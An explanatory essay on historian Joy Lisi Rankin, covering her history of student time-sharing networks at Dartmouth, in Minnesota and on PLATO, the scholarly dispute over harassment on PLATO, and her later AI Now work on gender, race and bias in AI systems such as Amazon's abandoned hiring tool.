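# Joy Lisi Rankin: from the history of computing to research on gender, race and power in AI

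## Who is Joy Lisi Rankin, and how did she become a historian of computing?

Joy Lisi Rankin is an American historian of computing. Her best-known work is *A People's History of Computing in the United States* (2018), a book about the students, teachers and other users who wrote programs, played games and exchanged messages on shared computers in the 1960s and 1970s, before home computers went on sale. She later led a research program on gender, race and power in artificial intelligence at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and was based at New York University when she worked there. She became a historian after earning a degree in mathematics and history and working for most of a decade in educational technology, and the question behind her research came from those years.

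### Dartmouth and a decade in educational technology

Rankin earned her undergraduate degree at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *Tech-Bro Culture Was Written in the Code* (Patten, 2018), a notice from the college's history department, lists her as a mathematics and history major in the class of 1998. According to her profile on Women Also Know History, a directory of women historians, she graduated magna cum laude and taught herself to code.

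Dartmouth, where Rankin studied, had been a center of American student computing in the 1960s. She told Overdue Conversations, a Columbia University Libraries podcast about archives, that as a student she had heard the "computing lore" and knew the college had email well before most people did. At the time, she had not looked into how that came about.

Before graduate school, Rankin worked in technology and education for almost ten years, spending some of that time with students on online learning platforms. She repeatedly saw students and teachers use tools in ways the designers hadn't intended, often to socialize or have fun. This was a practitioner's impression, which she has never presented as a measured result, but it gave her something to look for when she began to read history.

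### "Where are we?"

Rankin went on to a doctorate in history at Yale. The history of technology was one of her fields for the qualifying exams, which American doctoral students in history must pass, after extensive reading, before they start a dissertation. The books on computing that she read for it were mostly about business, first IBM and later Apple and Microsoft. The rest were about the military, especially the Second World War and the building of ENIAC, an early electronic computer for the US Army. She recalled her reaction on Overdue Conversations: "Where are we, and where are my students and my educators?"

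Other historians felt the gap too. The *CBI Newsletter* (2013) of the Charles Babbage Institute, the University of Minnesota's archive and research center for the history of information technology, observed that scholars were increasingly studying the social and cultural history of computing and the experiences of users. This turn toward users was already under way while Rankin was writing her dissertation. She brought to it a focus on users in schools and colleges, and a reason to expect that they had done something interesting.

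She still needed a place where the evidence might survive. In her reading, she came across a paragraph that mentioned in passing that Dartmouth had run a time-sharing system in the 1960s. She followed that up and found a set of school networks in Minnesota, and then PLATO, a computer system for teaching at the University of Illinois whose users also exchanged messages and played games. Those three cases became the core of her project.

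Rankin's dissertation was titled *Personal Computing before Personal Computers*, and the historian of science Daniel Kevles chaired the committee, according to RRCHNM's *Committee Members & Advisors*, part of a database of history dissertations. The title sounds like a contradiction without some idea of how people used computers before they could own one.

### Batch processing, time-sharing and BASIC

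In the early 1960s, computers were room-sized mainframes that only large companies and institutions could afford to buy or lease. In *How Minnesota Teachers Invented a Proto-Internet More Centered on Community Than Commerce*, Rankin (2019) puts the price of an IBM 360 in the mid-1960s at around $2 million, or about $15 million in 2018 dollars.

Because mainframes were so expensive, computing centers usually kept them busy and made people wait, an arrangement called batch processing. A programmer wrote out a program, transferred it to punched cards and handed the cards to an operator. The operator ran them through the mainframe along with everyone else's, and the programmer came back later for the printed results. If one card had a mistake, the programmer corrected it and joined the queue again. Getting a single program to work could take days or weeks.

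Time-sharing lets many people at separate terminals use one central computer at once. It works because people type and think very slowly by a computer's standards. In the 1960s the terminal was often a teletype, a kind of typewriter with a built-in printer, connected to the mainframe by a telephone line. When a student typed a command, the mainframe interrupted somebody else's program, checked for new requests, gave each one a small share of its processing time and then resumed the earlier program. The answer printed on the student's teletype. Because the computer switched so quickly, ten, twenty or a hundred people could write and run programs at the same time.

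Rankin explained on the podcast that "time-sharing" meant the computer divided up its own time, not that users took turns of five or ten minutes each.

A person at a terminal could now write a program, find the mistakes and fix them in minutes or hours. Because every terminal was connected to the same mainframe, people could also use it to send each other messages. In Rankin's example, a student in rural Maine could write to a student in Connecticut or Massachusetts at a time when long-distance phone calls were too expensive to make casually.

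Dartmouth's system began operating in 1964. It ran on a General Electric mainframe at the college, with teletypes at colleges and high schools across New England. Patten notes that undergraduates programmed it and did most of the maintenance. John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz, the two mathematics professors who led the effort, wanted all students to learn to program, including those with no interest in a technical career, because the college expected citizens to need the skill in the decades ahead. Rankin credits Kurtz with comparing computing to a library. In a library with closed stacks, the reader fills in a slip and a clerk fetches one book, much as an operator ran one deck of cards. Kurtz wanted computing to be like open stacks, where students walk in and browse.

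Open access was of little use to students who could not program, and the programming languages of the day suited specialists. Kemeny and Kurtz therefore created BASIC (Beginner's All-purpose Symbolic Instruction Code). Its commands were plain words such as PRINT and IF, and a novice could write a working program at the first sitting. BASIC later made it easier to share programs between different makes of computer. A program for an IBM computer generally would not run on a Hewlett-Packard machine, but many manufacturers produced their own versions of BASIC. These were similar enough that a program needed only small changes to move from one make to another, so a game from one school could end up in another state.

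Personal computing came before personal computers in the sense that one person could sit at a keyboard, get an answer straight away and try again. This is true if "personal" describes how someone uses a computer, but not if it means a machine that one person owns and controls, since on a time-sharing network an institution owned the mainframe and decided who could log on. Rankin cares mostly about use, and she sees the shared ownership as one of the attractions.

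### The Tomash Fellowship and the Minnesota research

The University of Minnesota's *Past Tomash Fellows* lists Rankin, of Yale, as the fellow for 2013–14. The Charles Babbage Institute awards the Adelle and Erwin Tomash Fellowship to support one graduate student's dissertation research in the history of computing. Earlier fellows include Janet Abbate, Nathan Ensmenger and Eden Medina, who all became established historians of computing. According to the call for applications that Tufts University posted for Rankin's year, the stipend was $14,000, and applicants had to have finished every requirement for the doctorate except researching and writing the dissertation. Fellows could work anywhere with suitable research facilities, though the institute preferred people who needed its own collections. They also had to remain students for the whole term, so Rankin must have completed her doctorate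 after the fellowship. She had it by mid-2018.

In October 2013 she presented some of this research in Portland, Maine, at a workshop of SIGCIS, the computing history group within the Society for the History of Technology. Her talk was titled "The Time-Sharing Movement: Building Educational Computing Networks in Minnesota 1965-75", and SIGCIS also gave her a grant at the meeting. The Charles Babbage Institute called the talk "particularly insightful" in its newsletter. The institute was paying her stipend at the time, so it was not a neutral judge, but its praise shows that specialists took the work seriously before she had published any of it.

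Rankin's first journal article on the subject, *Toward a History of Social Computing: Children, Classrooms, Campuses, and Communities* (Rankin, 2014), appeared in *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing*. In it, she argues that computing involves communication among many people as well as calculation, and that those people bring their norms, values and expectations with them. She wrote that historians had only begun to address how people made computing ubiquitous, and that the history of computing should include the human interactions that shaped and supported the digital world. At three pages, the article is too short to prove these claims. It is better read as a program of research on the people and places listed in its subtitle.

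The case study, "From the Mainframes to the Masses: A Participatory Computing Movement in Minnesota Education," came a year later. It ran to twenty pages in a special issue of the journal *Information and Culture* on the histories of the Internet. In *Histories of the Internet*, their introduction to the issue, the editors Haigh, Russell and Dutton (2015) noted that people use the word "Internet" for almost everything they do online, while most histories of it had kept to a narrow subject. They wanted histories of the many technical and social practices that converged in today's online world. By that standard, a 1960s school network on which teenagers swapped programs by telephone line is part of the Internet's history.

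Rankin retold the Minnesota story for general readers in her 2019 essay. It begins at University High School in Minneapolis, where a group of teachers arranged for a teletype in the 1965–66 school year and connected it by long-distance line to Dartmouth. The teachers then urged colleagues elsewhere to do the same, but no single school system could afford a mainframe. They found a solution in a 1943 state law, the Joint Exercise of Powers law, which let cities, counties or school systems jointly form a new legal body with its own budget for a specific purpose. In 1967, eighteen districts around Minneapolis and St. Paul used the law to set up a joint computing service for more than 130,000 students. Its network was called TIES, for Total Information for Educational Systems.

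TIES kept a shared library of programs. A student in one district could save a program there, and a student in another could use it and change it. In 1972 a mathematics teacher, Linda Borry, led an experiment in computer-composed music, and by 1974 students were playing a version of the dice game Yahtzee from a member school.

By then the Twin Cities had far better access to computing than most of the state. Legislators and administrators worried that this was unfair and that the cost of several separate networks was rising. Their concerns led in 1973 to the Minnesota Educational Computing Consortium (MECC), the state body that gave public schools access to computing. In the 1974–75 school year its network had about 800 terminals and served 84% of the state's public school students. The number of students outside the Twin Cities with access had tripled in two years. MECC also spread *The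 Oregon Trail*, a game about the westward journey from Missouri. Three student-teachers in Minneapolis had created it in 1971, and schools across the country later adopted it.

Rankin argues that Minnesotans deliberately treated computing as a public utility, like water or electricity. The legal and institutional evidence for this is solid, because the joint board and the state consortium were both responsible for providing access. It is harder to say how much computing the typical student did. A little over 26,000 students logged on to TIES in 1970–71, about one in five of the 130,000 with which the network had started. The true share was probably lower, because TIES had added more districts by then. Being "served" by a network could mean only that there was a teletype somewhere in the building. Rankin's account of how students felt about computing also relies on the TIES newsletters, and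 an organization's own newsletter is more likely to report enthusiasm than lack of use.

Her contrast between community and commerce also needs some qualification, as her own essay shows. Minnesota was home to Control Data, Honeywell and UNIVAC, which sold mainframes to the government, the military and other industries, and Rankin traces the schools' enthusiasm to the importance of computing in the state. Thomas Misa, the Charles Babbage Institute's director, published a history of that industry in 2013, *Digital State*, with data on nearly 250 firms. The civic network Rankin describes grew up alongside a large commercial and military business, and it seems unlikely to have appeared so early without one.

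### Michigan State, *Lady Science* and film work

By mid-2018, Rankin's book was available for pre-order, and her profile on Women Also Know History listed her affiliation as Michigan State University, without a title or department. Her position there had apparently ended by February 2019, when the author note to her Minnesota essay described her as an independent scholar.

Alongside her academic articles, Rankin wrote for *Lady Science*, a magazine and podcast, and was a contributing editor there. The earliest pieces listed in her profile date from the summer of 2015: "Queens of Code" and an appreciation of *The Bletchley Circle*, a television drama about women who had been wartime codebreakers. Essays on Ada Lovelace and Charles Babbage, Florence Nightingale's mathematics, and eugenics followed in 2016 and 2017, several of them in partnership with another magazine, *The New Inquiry*. Many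 of these pieces are about women in mathematics and computing, a subject absent from the titles of her two journal articles. She had therefore published several pieces on gender before her book came out and before she moved into research on AI.

Her Penguin Random House author page credits her as a consultant on the television show *Girls Code* and on two documentaries: *The Queen of Code*, about the programming pioneer Grace Hopper, and *The Birth of BASIC*, about the language that Kemeny and Kurtz created at her old college.

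## What does A People's History of Computing argue, and does it hold up?

Harvard University Press published Rankin's book in October 2018. In it, Rankin argues that students and teachers made computing personal and social on shared networks in the 1960s and 1970s, before companies sold computers for the home. The title echoes Howard Zinn's *A People's History of the United States*, which told the country's history from the perspective of ordinary and powerless people.

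Rankin wrote *A People's History of Computing* to challenge what she calls the Silicon Valley mythology, the story that a few male inventors in California created personal computing. Gillian Terzis writes in her review for The Nation, *Computers Were Supposed to Be Good*, that Rankin finds the promise of computing in using a computer, regardless of who owns it. Rankin calls the people who used and shaped computing as a shared resource "computing citizens", and those who later bought it consumers.

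The word "citizen" has a source in the period. Rankin explains in a 2018 *Slate* essay, adapted from the book, that Kemeny and Kurtz spoke of computing "citizenship" at Dartmouth. As part of the duties of citizenship, the college's Kiewit Computation Center used its newsletter to ask users to delete programs they no longer needed, which freed scarce storage for others, and to give their best ones to a common library.

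On Overdue Conversations, Rankin added that so few people remember this because Steve Jobs and others, in persuading Americans to buy computers, erased the fact that many had already used them without buying anything. The book's three cases are much better evidence for what happened in schools and colleges than for why people forgot it.

### Dartmouth

According to The Nation, 80% of Dartmouth's students and 40% of its faculty used the time-sharing system. Most universities charged for computer time, but Dartmouth's students paid nothing, so Kurtz's comparison with an open-stack library was fairly accurate. One student used the computer to print his Christmas cards, and another printed a form letter telling his mother he was too busy to write and needed money. The system also had a chatroom called Conference XYZ.

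Much of the use behind the 80% figure was homework, because about three-quarters of first-year students took a mathematics course and, as Rankin notes in her *Slate* essay, had to write several BASIC programs to pass it. The Christmas cards and the chatroom are better evidence that students used the system for their own purposes, because no professor had assigned them.

Rankin contrasts Dartmouth's open access to computing with MIT, where she says only a few people, often scientists and engineers, could use the mainframe directly. This contrast is a little too simple, since Nursing Clio's *Take Back the Net*, a review by the historian Lara Freidenfelds, credits professors at both places with devising time-sharing. Dartmouth's more distinctive step was to offer it to the whole college.

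Off campus, access was very unequal. Seven of the first nine schools to join the network were private and all-male. The boys at the private schools had a teletype connection for 72 hours a week, while public school students had one for 40 hours.

### Minnesota

Minnesota, with its school cooperative TIES and statewide consortium MECC, is Rankin's best case for computing as a public utility. Officials there had equality in mind from early on. Rankin quotes Donald Holznagel, who worked for TIES and hoped that teaching computing in public schools would "insure a common experience for all children." By the 1977–78 school year, she reports, Minnesota students logged more than 5,000 sessions on a typical day.

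*The Oregon Trail* shows how a program on such a network could be improved. According to Smithsonian Magazine, one of its creators revised the game after reading the diaries of people who had made the journey. He tied events to places, so that snow and injuries to oxen in rough terrain could happen only after 950 miles, where the trail reaches the Rockies. Because the diaries often mentioned help from American Indians, he added encounters with friendly tribes. The new version went onto the state's UNIVAC mainframe in 1975.

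Not everyone at a terminal was exploring or inventing, though. Technics History's *Computer Lessons* (2026) points out that as early as 1965 Dartmouth's system was giving high school students in Minnesota math drills, in which the computer set problems and the students answered them. Educators who wanted students to master the computer saw this as the opposite of their goal. Rankin's totals for terminals and users do not separate students who wrote programs from those who did drills, so it is hard to say how many were computing citizens in her sense.

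In 1978 MECC signed a contract with Apple to supply schools with computers, and it adapted *The Oregon Trail* for the Apple II. By the 1990s the consortium was making money, and the state sold it to venture capitalists. Terzis reads this as the loss of a digital commons to private profit. That is a fair description of the sale, but the 1978 contract fits poorly with the idea that salesmen talked the public out of shared computing, because the buyer was a public body, the one Rankin most admires, and it was buying the machines for public schools. Students still did not have to pay, but they stood to lose the network, since a standalone computer did not connect them to other users.

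On Overdue Conversations, Rankin was cautious about whether a public utility would have turned out better. She thought it could eventually have put a terminal in every home, networked from the start. But she expected that regulation would have covered things like the cost of phone lines and perhaps monopoly, and she doubted that American law would have protected women or minorities from abuse. When the interviewer asked whether today's online problems would have appeared anyway, she agreed completely.

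### PLATO

PLATO (Programmed Logic for Automated Teaching Operations) was a computer system at the University of Illinois. An early lesson, from 1963, used a simulated laboratory and an interactive quiz to teach nursing students how to treat heart attacks. Of the three systems, PLATO was the closest to a modern personal computer, because each terminal had its own plasma screen instead of a printer.

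PLATO's promoters presented it as a teaching machine when they sought military funding, but users soon found other purposes for it. Stuart Umpleby, a graduate student, saw it as a "mass communications system with feedback," and Valarie Lamont made games with an activist bent. People also wrote to each other in notes files, where one user posted a note and others added replies, as on later message boards.

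Several years of these exchanges survive, including women's complaints about harassment, and Rankin used them to document how people treated one another. According to The Nation's summary of the book, men on PLATO mocked and talked down to women, and abusive and obscene messages were common among gamers. Some of the hostility happened offline, including crank calls and physical threats in computer labs and restrooms.

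Audrey Watters, who was writing her own history of teaching machines, gave the book a mostly warm review in "Teaching Machines" (2018). Her sharpest reservation about the PLATO chapters was that Rankin does not connect PLATO to the devices that educational psychologists had built in the 1950s and 1960s. Rankin mentions that PLATO was supposed to individualize instruction, but she focuses on community. The omission matters because the university built PLATO to teach, and readers who know only its social side could easily mistake that by-product for its purpose.

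### What the sources can show

Rankin relies heavily on newsletters, preserved messages and the memories of former users. The Dartmouth newsletter, like the one from TIES, is a weak guide to how the average student felt, but it is good evidence of what the computing center's staff wanted and how they talked about each other. Rankin also talked to or emailed many Dartmouth alumni. They could tell her things that nobody had written down, but they were recalling events from half a century earlier, and people with happy memories are probably the most likely to answer a historian's email.

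The notes files are the most valuable of the three because users wrote them at the time, for each other. A complaint from, say, 1974 shows that a woman objected to something, and the replies show how people reacted. It doesn't show how many women had the same experience, because anyone who put up with harassment silently or stopped using the system left no complaint, and neither did anyone who had nothing to complain about.

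### Gender and race at Dartmouth

Dartmouth did not admit women as undergraduates until 1972, and its students in the 1960s were mostly white and well-off. In her *Slate* essay, Rankin argues that their computing took on the character of their social life. The Kiewit center stood at the end of the street known as Fraternity Row. The football team was winning Ivy League championships, and students could play at least three football games on the network. In 1962, students working under Kemeny and Kurtz gave a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) the acronym SCALP, which fitted the college's unofficial mascot, a caricature of a Native American.

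Men brought dates to the center to show off. Rankin noticed that the alumni who told her these stories didn't mention that many of the women could program just as well. These women came from Smith, Mount Holyoke and other women's colleges and had their own access to computing, often through Dartmouth's network.

Women also worked at the center, as programmers, operators and librarians. Janet Price had a doctorate, lectured on the programming language FORTRAN and wrote programs for the faculty. The newsletter called her "Mrs. Price" while giving male colleagues their academic titles, according to The Nation. When the newsletter's editor, Lois Woodard, left, the announcement explained what her husband would be doing next. Nancy Broadhead described her own job as part-time operator and consultant, "and probably more appropriately housemother." Kemeny, by then the college's president, predicted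 in a speech that housewives would use home terminals to program chores and nutritious meals. Rankin complains that he did not mention the women on his own staff, who by her estimate made up half of it.

The newsletter is an excellent source for this argument because its editors weren't trying to make a point about gender, and Rankin can compare how they wrote about men and women doing similar work.

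Rankin said on Overdue Conversations that a group of affluent young white men at Dartmouth had created a computing culture that reflected their social world and in some ways amplified it. She was correcting some readers who took her to mean that the students had set out to make computing masculine. The evidence supports her more modest claim well.

Rankin's next claim, that the masculine culture spread from Dartmouth across the country, is harder to accept as it stands. She argues that it spread through the network, through a presidential science committee on which Kemeny and Kurtz served, and above all through BASIC. The software certainly spread. Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment Corporation advertised "Dartmouth-like" systems, and a Kiewit report claimed that perhaps millions of students had learned computing the Dartmouth way. But a girl in a Minneapolis public school could learn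 BASIC without hearing about Fraternity Row. Minnesota is a natural test because its school computing began on a line to Dartmouth, and Rankin's own essay on the state describes nothing like the Kiewit teletype room. To show that the culture spread with the language, she would need to compare schools that used BASIC with similar schools that did not.

Another difficulty is the timing of Rankin's claim that many women were gradually pushed out of computing as it professionalized in the 1960s and 1970s. For *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Computing*, Misa (2021) assembled about 50,000 records from 1950 to 1980, a period for which US government workforce statistics are thin or missing. The records came from the rosters of six computer user groups and from the membership and conference lists of the Association for Computing Machinery. Misa concluded that the data revise common beliefs about when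 gender bias in computing emerged. One college's newsletter can show how people treated the women who worked there, but any claim about the whole profession has to be consistent with counts like Misa's.

### How reviewers received it

Most reviewers liked the book, and most accepted its main claim. Terzis called it "powerful and densely detailed." Freidenfelds had assumed that Mark Zuckerberg and his peers created networked communities. She wrote in Nursing Clio that Rankin had given those communities a new origin story. She also stressed that the communities Rankin described were not utopias.

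Josh Specht made the strongest claim for the book in his review, *A People's History of Computing in the United States* (Australian Book Review, 2019). He wrote that Rankin "provides enough evidence to bury the Silicon Valley Myth," as quoted by the bookseller Fishpond. Her evidence does refute the part of the myth in which personal computing starts with Apple. But a study of three educational networks cannot show how much credit Californian companies deserve for bringing small, cheap computers into millions of homes.

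Bix (2019) reviewed the book for the journal *History of Education Quarterly*. Barker dissented in *A People's History of Computing in the United States*, a short notice on a personal website, finding the book's discussion of feminism forced. Barker had read three or four chapters and skimmed the rest, so this is a reaction to the Dartmouth material more than a judgment of the whole book.

### The dispute over PLATO

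The most serious challenge came before publication. In March 2017, Rankin gave a talk of about 20 minutes, "Performing Gender on PLATO," at a conference at the Computer History Museum in California. In a later description quoted in *Women in Tech Shaped eLearning History, but Controversy Lingers Over What Happened* (Etherington, 2018), she said she had argued that PLATO reinforced Cold War gender roles between about 1960 and 1975, and had cited women's complaints of harassment as evidence that misogyny on social media has a long history. The talk was her first focused analysis of the subject, and she wanted feedback.

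Some of her wording was stronger than that summary. Inside Higher Ed quotes her referring to "endemic misogyny" and likening PLATO to a "fortress of patriarchal heterosexual power in American computing."

That May, Brian Dear, an independent scholar who was finishing a book on PLATO, published a long rebuttal titled *A response to a SIGCIS Command Line panel session presentation on PLATO*. He announced it to the mailing list of SIGCIS, the computing historians' group that had held the conference. Dear said the talk contained numerous historical errors and that its picture of the system contradicted what roughly 1,000 PLATO people had told him over more than thirty years. He had contacted women Rankin named, and they disagreed with her reading of what they had said or done. He also objected to judging a 1974 forum through the gender studies of 2017, since people in 1974 had no settled customs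 for behavior online.

Historians on the list disagreed about Dear's critique, and several defended Rankin. Christopher Leslie, of New York University, told Dear that it was unreasonable to hold a short talk to the standard of a book. Mar Hicks, a historian of women in British computing and one of the conference's organizers, thought Dear had misunderstood many of Rankin's points. Ian King, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, found the critique well considered and said it left him unsure that her scholarship was robust. He wanted Rankin to reply just as thoroughly.

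The discussion then turned to method. Gerardo Con Diaz, a historian of technology, argued that participants often don't notice the gender politics around them, so their memories cannot take precedence over an analysis of the documents. He estimated that a written version of a 20-minute talk would need 40 to 60 citations, far too many to present aloud. Walker (2017) replied that speakers usually send a commentator a written version with its sources, and that she quotes a few telling documents so that listeners know she isn't making things up. Meryl Alper, a communication scholar, answered the charge of anachronism by saying that gender studies has roots older than the 1970s.

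Con Diaz is right about patterns. Most people on a network never see most of what happens there, so a thousand contented users and a file full of complaints can both be genuine. But his argument doesn't answer everything Dear raised. A woman who says a historian misread her message is the best witness to what she meant, even after forty years, and a theory of gender doesn't correct a wrong date or job title. Dear's interviews can't show that the harassment didn't happen. Whether it was "endemic" depends on how common it was, which can't be measured from a collection of complaints or fond memories.

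Michigan State University, where Rankin was an assistant professor, opened a research misconduct case on the basis of Dear's essay. Dear denied having asked for one. Inside Higher Ed reported that the inquiry panel found no evidence of misconduct and said that Dear's strong disagreement with Rankin's conclusions did not mean they resulted from misconduct. The panel did not decide whether Rankin or Dear was right about PLATO.

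The book came out seventeen months after the rebuttal and kept the central claim that men harassed women on PLATO. Reviewers described the extent of the harassment differently. Terzis reported that abusive messages were rife among gamers, while Freidenfelds wrote that women "sometimes complained of harassment" in communities where they still found ways to make their mark. Neither reviewer reports Rankin calling misogyny on PLATO endemic. The notes files better support Freidenfelds's wording, as they are firm evidence that harassment took place and that women objected at the time.

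## What did Rankin do at AI Now, and why does she think AI needs history?

New York University launched the AI Now Institute in November 2017 to study how AI affects people and their civil rights. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* names the founders as Kate Crawford, who also worked at Microsoft Research, and Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google. The institute has operated independently since mid-2022 and no longer takes corporate donations.

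Rankin seems to have joined AI Now in 2019. She was still an independent scholar that February, and in December she co-wrote the *AI Now 2019 Report*, which covered the growing movements to halt risky uses of AI, with Crawford, Dobbe and thirteen others. Her departure is harder to date. She was the institute's Research Lead in January 2021, according to the author note on People of Color in Tech's reprint of *Whitewashing Tech* (2021), but she isn't on its current team list.

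AI Now's post *Gender, Race and Power* shows that the institute began its program on gender, race and power in AI before Rankin came to lead it. In "Whitewashing Tech", Rankin wrote that the program used history to expose the unequal power behind AI and help people act on it. Her models were Ella Baker and Septima Clark, civil rights organizers who treated community education and literacy as the groundwork for social change. Rankin wanted to spread a similar literacy about power in AI. She also spoke about bias, algorithms and surveillance at a United Nations conference.

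### *Discriminating Systems*

West, Whittaker and Crawford published the program's first report, *Discriminating Systems*, in April 2019, after spending a year reviewing research from computer science, the social sciences and the humanities. They concluded that discrimination inside AI companies and discrimination by AI systems are two versions of one problem. They described a feedback loop in which a small, mostly white, affluent and male group builds the systems, and the people the industry excludes are also the ones its products harm.

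They reported that women wrote only 18% of the papers at leading AI conferences, which may indicate their share of researchers, and held only 15% of AI research jobs at Facebook and 10% at Google. Black employees made up only 2.5% of Google's workforce and 4% of Facebook's and Microsoft's, but these figures cover whole companies, so they are only a rough guide to AI teams. Companies also choose which figures to publish. Rankin later pointed out that Google had begun counting multiracial employees once in each racial category they belonged to, which made its progress look greater and comparisons with earlier years harder.

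West and colleagues had good evidence of discrimination at work and of biased products, but the connection between the two is less certain. One of their examples is Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of more than 15,000 photographs for testing face recognition. Only 7% show Black people, because the photographs came from news coverage in the early 2000s, when the media mostly featured white men. A more varied team might have noticed this skew sooner, but researchers would need to compare similar systems built by different teams to show that a team's makeup affects how biased its product is.

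### What carried over from the book

Rankin's book had shown how people at Dartmouth overlooked the women who worked in its computing center, and credit for technical work became a main theme of her writing at AI Now. She also kept the idea that technology reflects and amplifies the society around it.

The larger change in Rankin's thinking was about race. She said on Overdue Conversations that she had not written about racism explicitly in the book, and that since publishing it she had thought more about how "all of this computing is white and not made explicit as such." She meant the institutions as well as the people at the terminals. Dartmouth was a historically white college with the resources to build a network, and PLATO came out of a military-funded laboratory at another historically white institution. She wanted historians to ask how such places got their money and who gained access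 as a result.

This is a useful correction to a book about computing as a shared resource, because a college needs a mainframe before it can share one. But it is still a proposal for research, which a historian could test by comparing what the federal government and computer manufacturers gave to Dartmouth and Illinois with what they gave to historically Black colleges in the same years.

### "Whitewashing Tech" and five forms of erasure

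Rankin stated her views from this period most fully in "Whitewashing Tech: Why the Erasures of the Past Matter Today", which the AI Now Institute dates to October 1, 2020. She begins with Gertrude Blanch, a mathematician with a doctorate from Cornell. In the 1930s Blanch led the Mathematical Tables Project, in which nearly 450 people calculated logarithms and other values for government, the military, finance and science. Blanch wrote papers about the work, but for most of her time on the project her male supervisor, Arnold Lowan, got the credit.

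The essay describes five forms of erasure. The first is losing credit, as Blanch did. Another is valuing work by who does it. Navajo women played a key part in making semiconductors for Fairchild, yet their work was seen as a feminine "labor of love".

Rankin also argues that women and minorities lost their places as computing gained prestige. Her main example is Britain, where women were central to the computing workforce during and after the Second World War. The Civil Service then decided that men would suit the jobs better and replaced skilled women with unqualified men. Mar Hicks tells this story in *Programmed Inequality*, which Rankin cited on the podcast for the general pattern, along with Nathan Ensmenger's *The Computer Boys Take Over*.

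The fourth form is employers' preference for masculine traits. In the 1960s, companies used personality profiles of working programmers to find new ones. One of the few traits that set these programmers apart from other white-collar workers was an apparent "disinterest in people". Companies then looked for that trait in applicants, so it became a qualification even though it was an accident of early hiring.

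In the last form, skilled women appear only as housewives or inept users. As an example, Rankin returns to Kemeny's speech about home terminals. According to the essay, he gave it at the opening of Dartmouth's new computing center in 1966, before he became the college's president.

The cases of Blanch and the British Civil Service are the strongest because each involves identifiable people and decisions. Rankin is less convincing when she writes that the distinction between front-end and back-end developers arose to diminish women's coding. Front-end developers build what a user sees, and back-end developers build what runs on the server, so the terms have an ordinary technical use. Lower pay for front-end work would show that employers valued it less, but not why the distinction arose.

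"Erasure" also covers two different wrongs here. Blanch did the work but lost the credit, so she needed her name on the papers. An applicant who failed a personality test never got to do any work that could be erased, and needed a fair hiring process.

### Women's share of computer science degrees

As evidence that women were pushed out in the United States, Rankin writes that they earned nearly 40% of undergraduate computer science degrees in the mid-1980s and 15% by 2010. The federal National Center for Education Statistics (NCES, 2022) puts the peak at 37.1%, in 1983–84, and the share in 2009–10 at 18.1%. Her 2010 figure is about three points too low, but she is right that the share fell severely. Between 1985–86 and 1995–96, the number of women graduating dropped by 55%, from 15,129 to 6,749, while the number of men dropped by 35%.

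Her explanation fits the dates less well. She names veterans returning from the Second World War, who took science and engineering jobs from women, as one of the forces that drove women and minorities out of American computing. But they came home almost forty years before women's share of degrees peaked, and that share rose almost without a break from 12.9% in 1969–70 to its peak.

Women may have been losing good jobs in computing while more of them were studying it. The early degree figures don't show whether this happened. American colleges awarded only 87 bachelor's degrees in computing in 1964–65, so most programmers of the time must have trained some other way. The collapse after the mid-1980s needs a separate explanation, whatever happened to women in the workforce of the 1960s.

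Women's share of degrees has since recovered a little, reaching 21.9% in 2020–21, when 22,953 women graduated, more than three times as many as in 2009–10. In the Computing Research Association (CRA)'s 2025 survey, women were 24.4% of students enrolled in computer science bachelor's programs. Enrollment is not the same as graduation, but women's share is clearly rising. Rankin was writing about diversity in the field generally when she described "minimal progress". The phrase was a fair description of the degree share in 2020 but is somewhat too gloomy now.

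### Why AI would need history

Rankin makes her case about AI briefly in the essay and again on Overdue Conversations. She has in mind systems already in everyday use, such as those that rank job applicants or watch students during online exams, and neither the essay nor the interview takes up the risk of an AI catastrophe. Her argument has four steps:

1. People collect the data that AI systems use, and people decide how to classify them.
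2. Those classifications are not neutral, because they carry the hierarchies of the society that made them.
3. Systems built on the data reproduce those hierarchies.
4. Anyone who wants to build AI responsibly therefore has to reckon with history.

Her example in the essay is a hiring tool that Amazon built and abandoned. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women*, that a team at the company had been working since 2014 on programs that used resumes to rate applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon knew that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. According to Dastin, the software marked down resumes containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

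Software of this kind can favor men without anyone programming it to. It learns which features past resumes had in common and scores new ones by how well they match. If most of the past resumes came from men, the word "women's" counts against an applicant. In *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman wrote that a system trained this way is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Amazon's engineers made the software treat the terms it had penalized as neutral, but they couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate based on others. It already favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' resumes.

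This closely resembles the personality profiles of the 1960s, because in both cases an employer described the people it already had and then looked for more like them. A historian who knew about the profiles could have warned Amazon before anyone wrote any code, which is the best argument for Rankin's conclusion.

It is easy to accept that people collect and classify the data, since applicants wrote the resumes and Amazon decided which ones to keep and what to learn from them. But Rankin goes too far in saying that classification is "always hierarchical." A weather service can sort clouds by shape without ranking people. Her claim is much more plausible for records of hiring, policing or credit, whose purpose is to choose between people.

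Even then, the records may not show where a hierarchy came from. Rankin says the tool learned from Amazon's hiring practices, and West and colleagues say it compared applicants with previous hires. The Week's *Amazon axes ‘sexist’ AI recruiting tool* says the data came mainly from male applicants. The tool may have copied Amazon's own prejudice if it learned from the company's choices, or an imbalance that began in schools and colleges if it learned from whoever had applied. The software would penalize "women's" either way, but the company would have different problems to fix.

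Rankin's third step, that the systems reproduce old hierarchies, is true of the Amazon tool but not of every system. She writes that AI models encode all the inequities of our social and political systems and that "There is no escaping this." Developers can escape some of it if they change the data, predict something else or decline to build the system, as West and colleagues recommend in some cases. Amazon dropped its tool in 2017 and said its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates. Bias may not have been the only reason, since Arab News's version of the Reuters story (2018) adds that the technology was returning results almost at random. The case shows how a system can learn to discriminate, but it provides no evidence that any woman missed out on a job.

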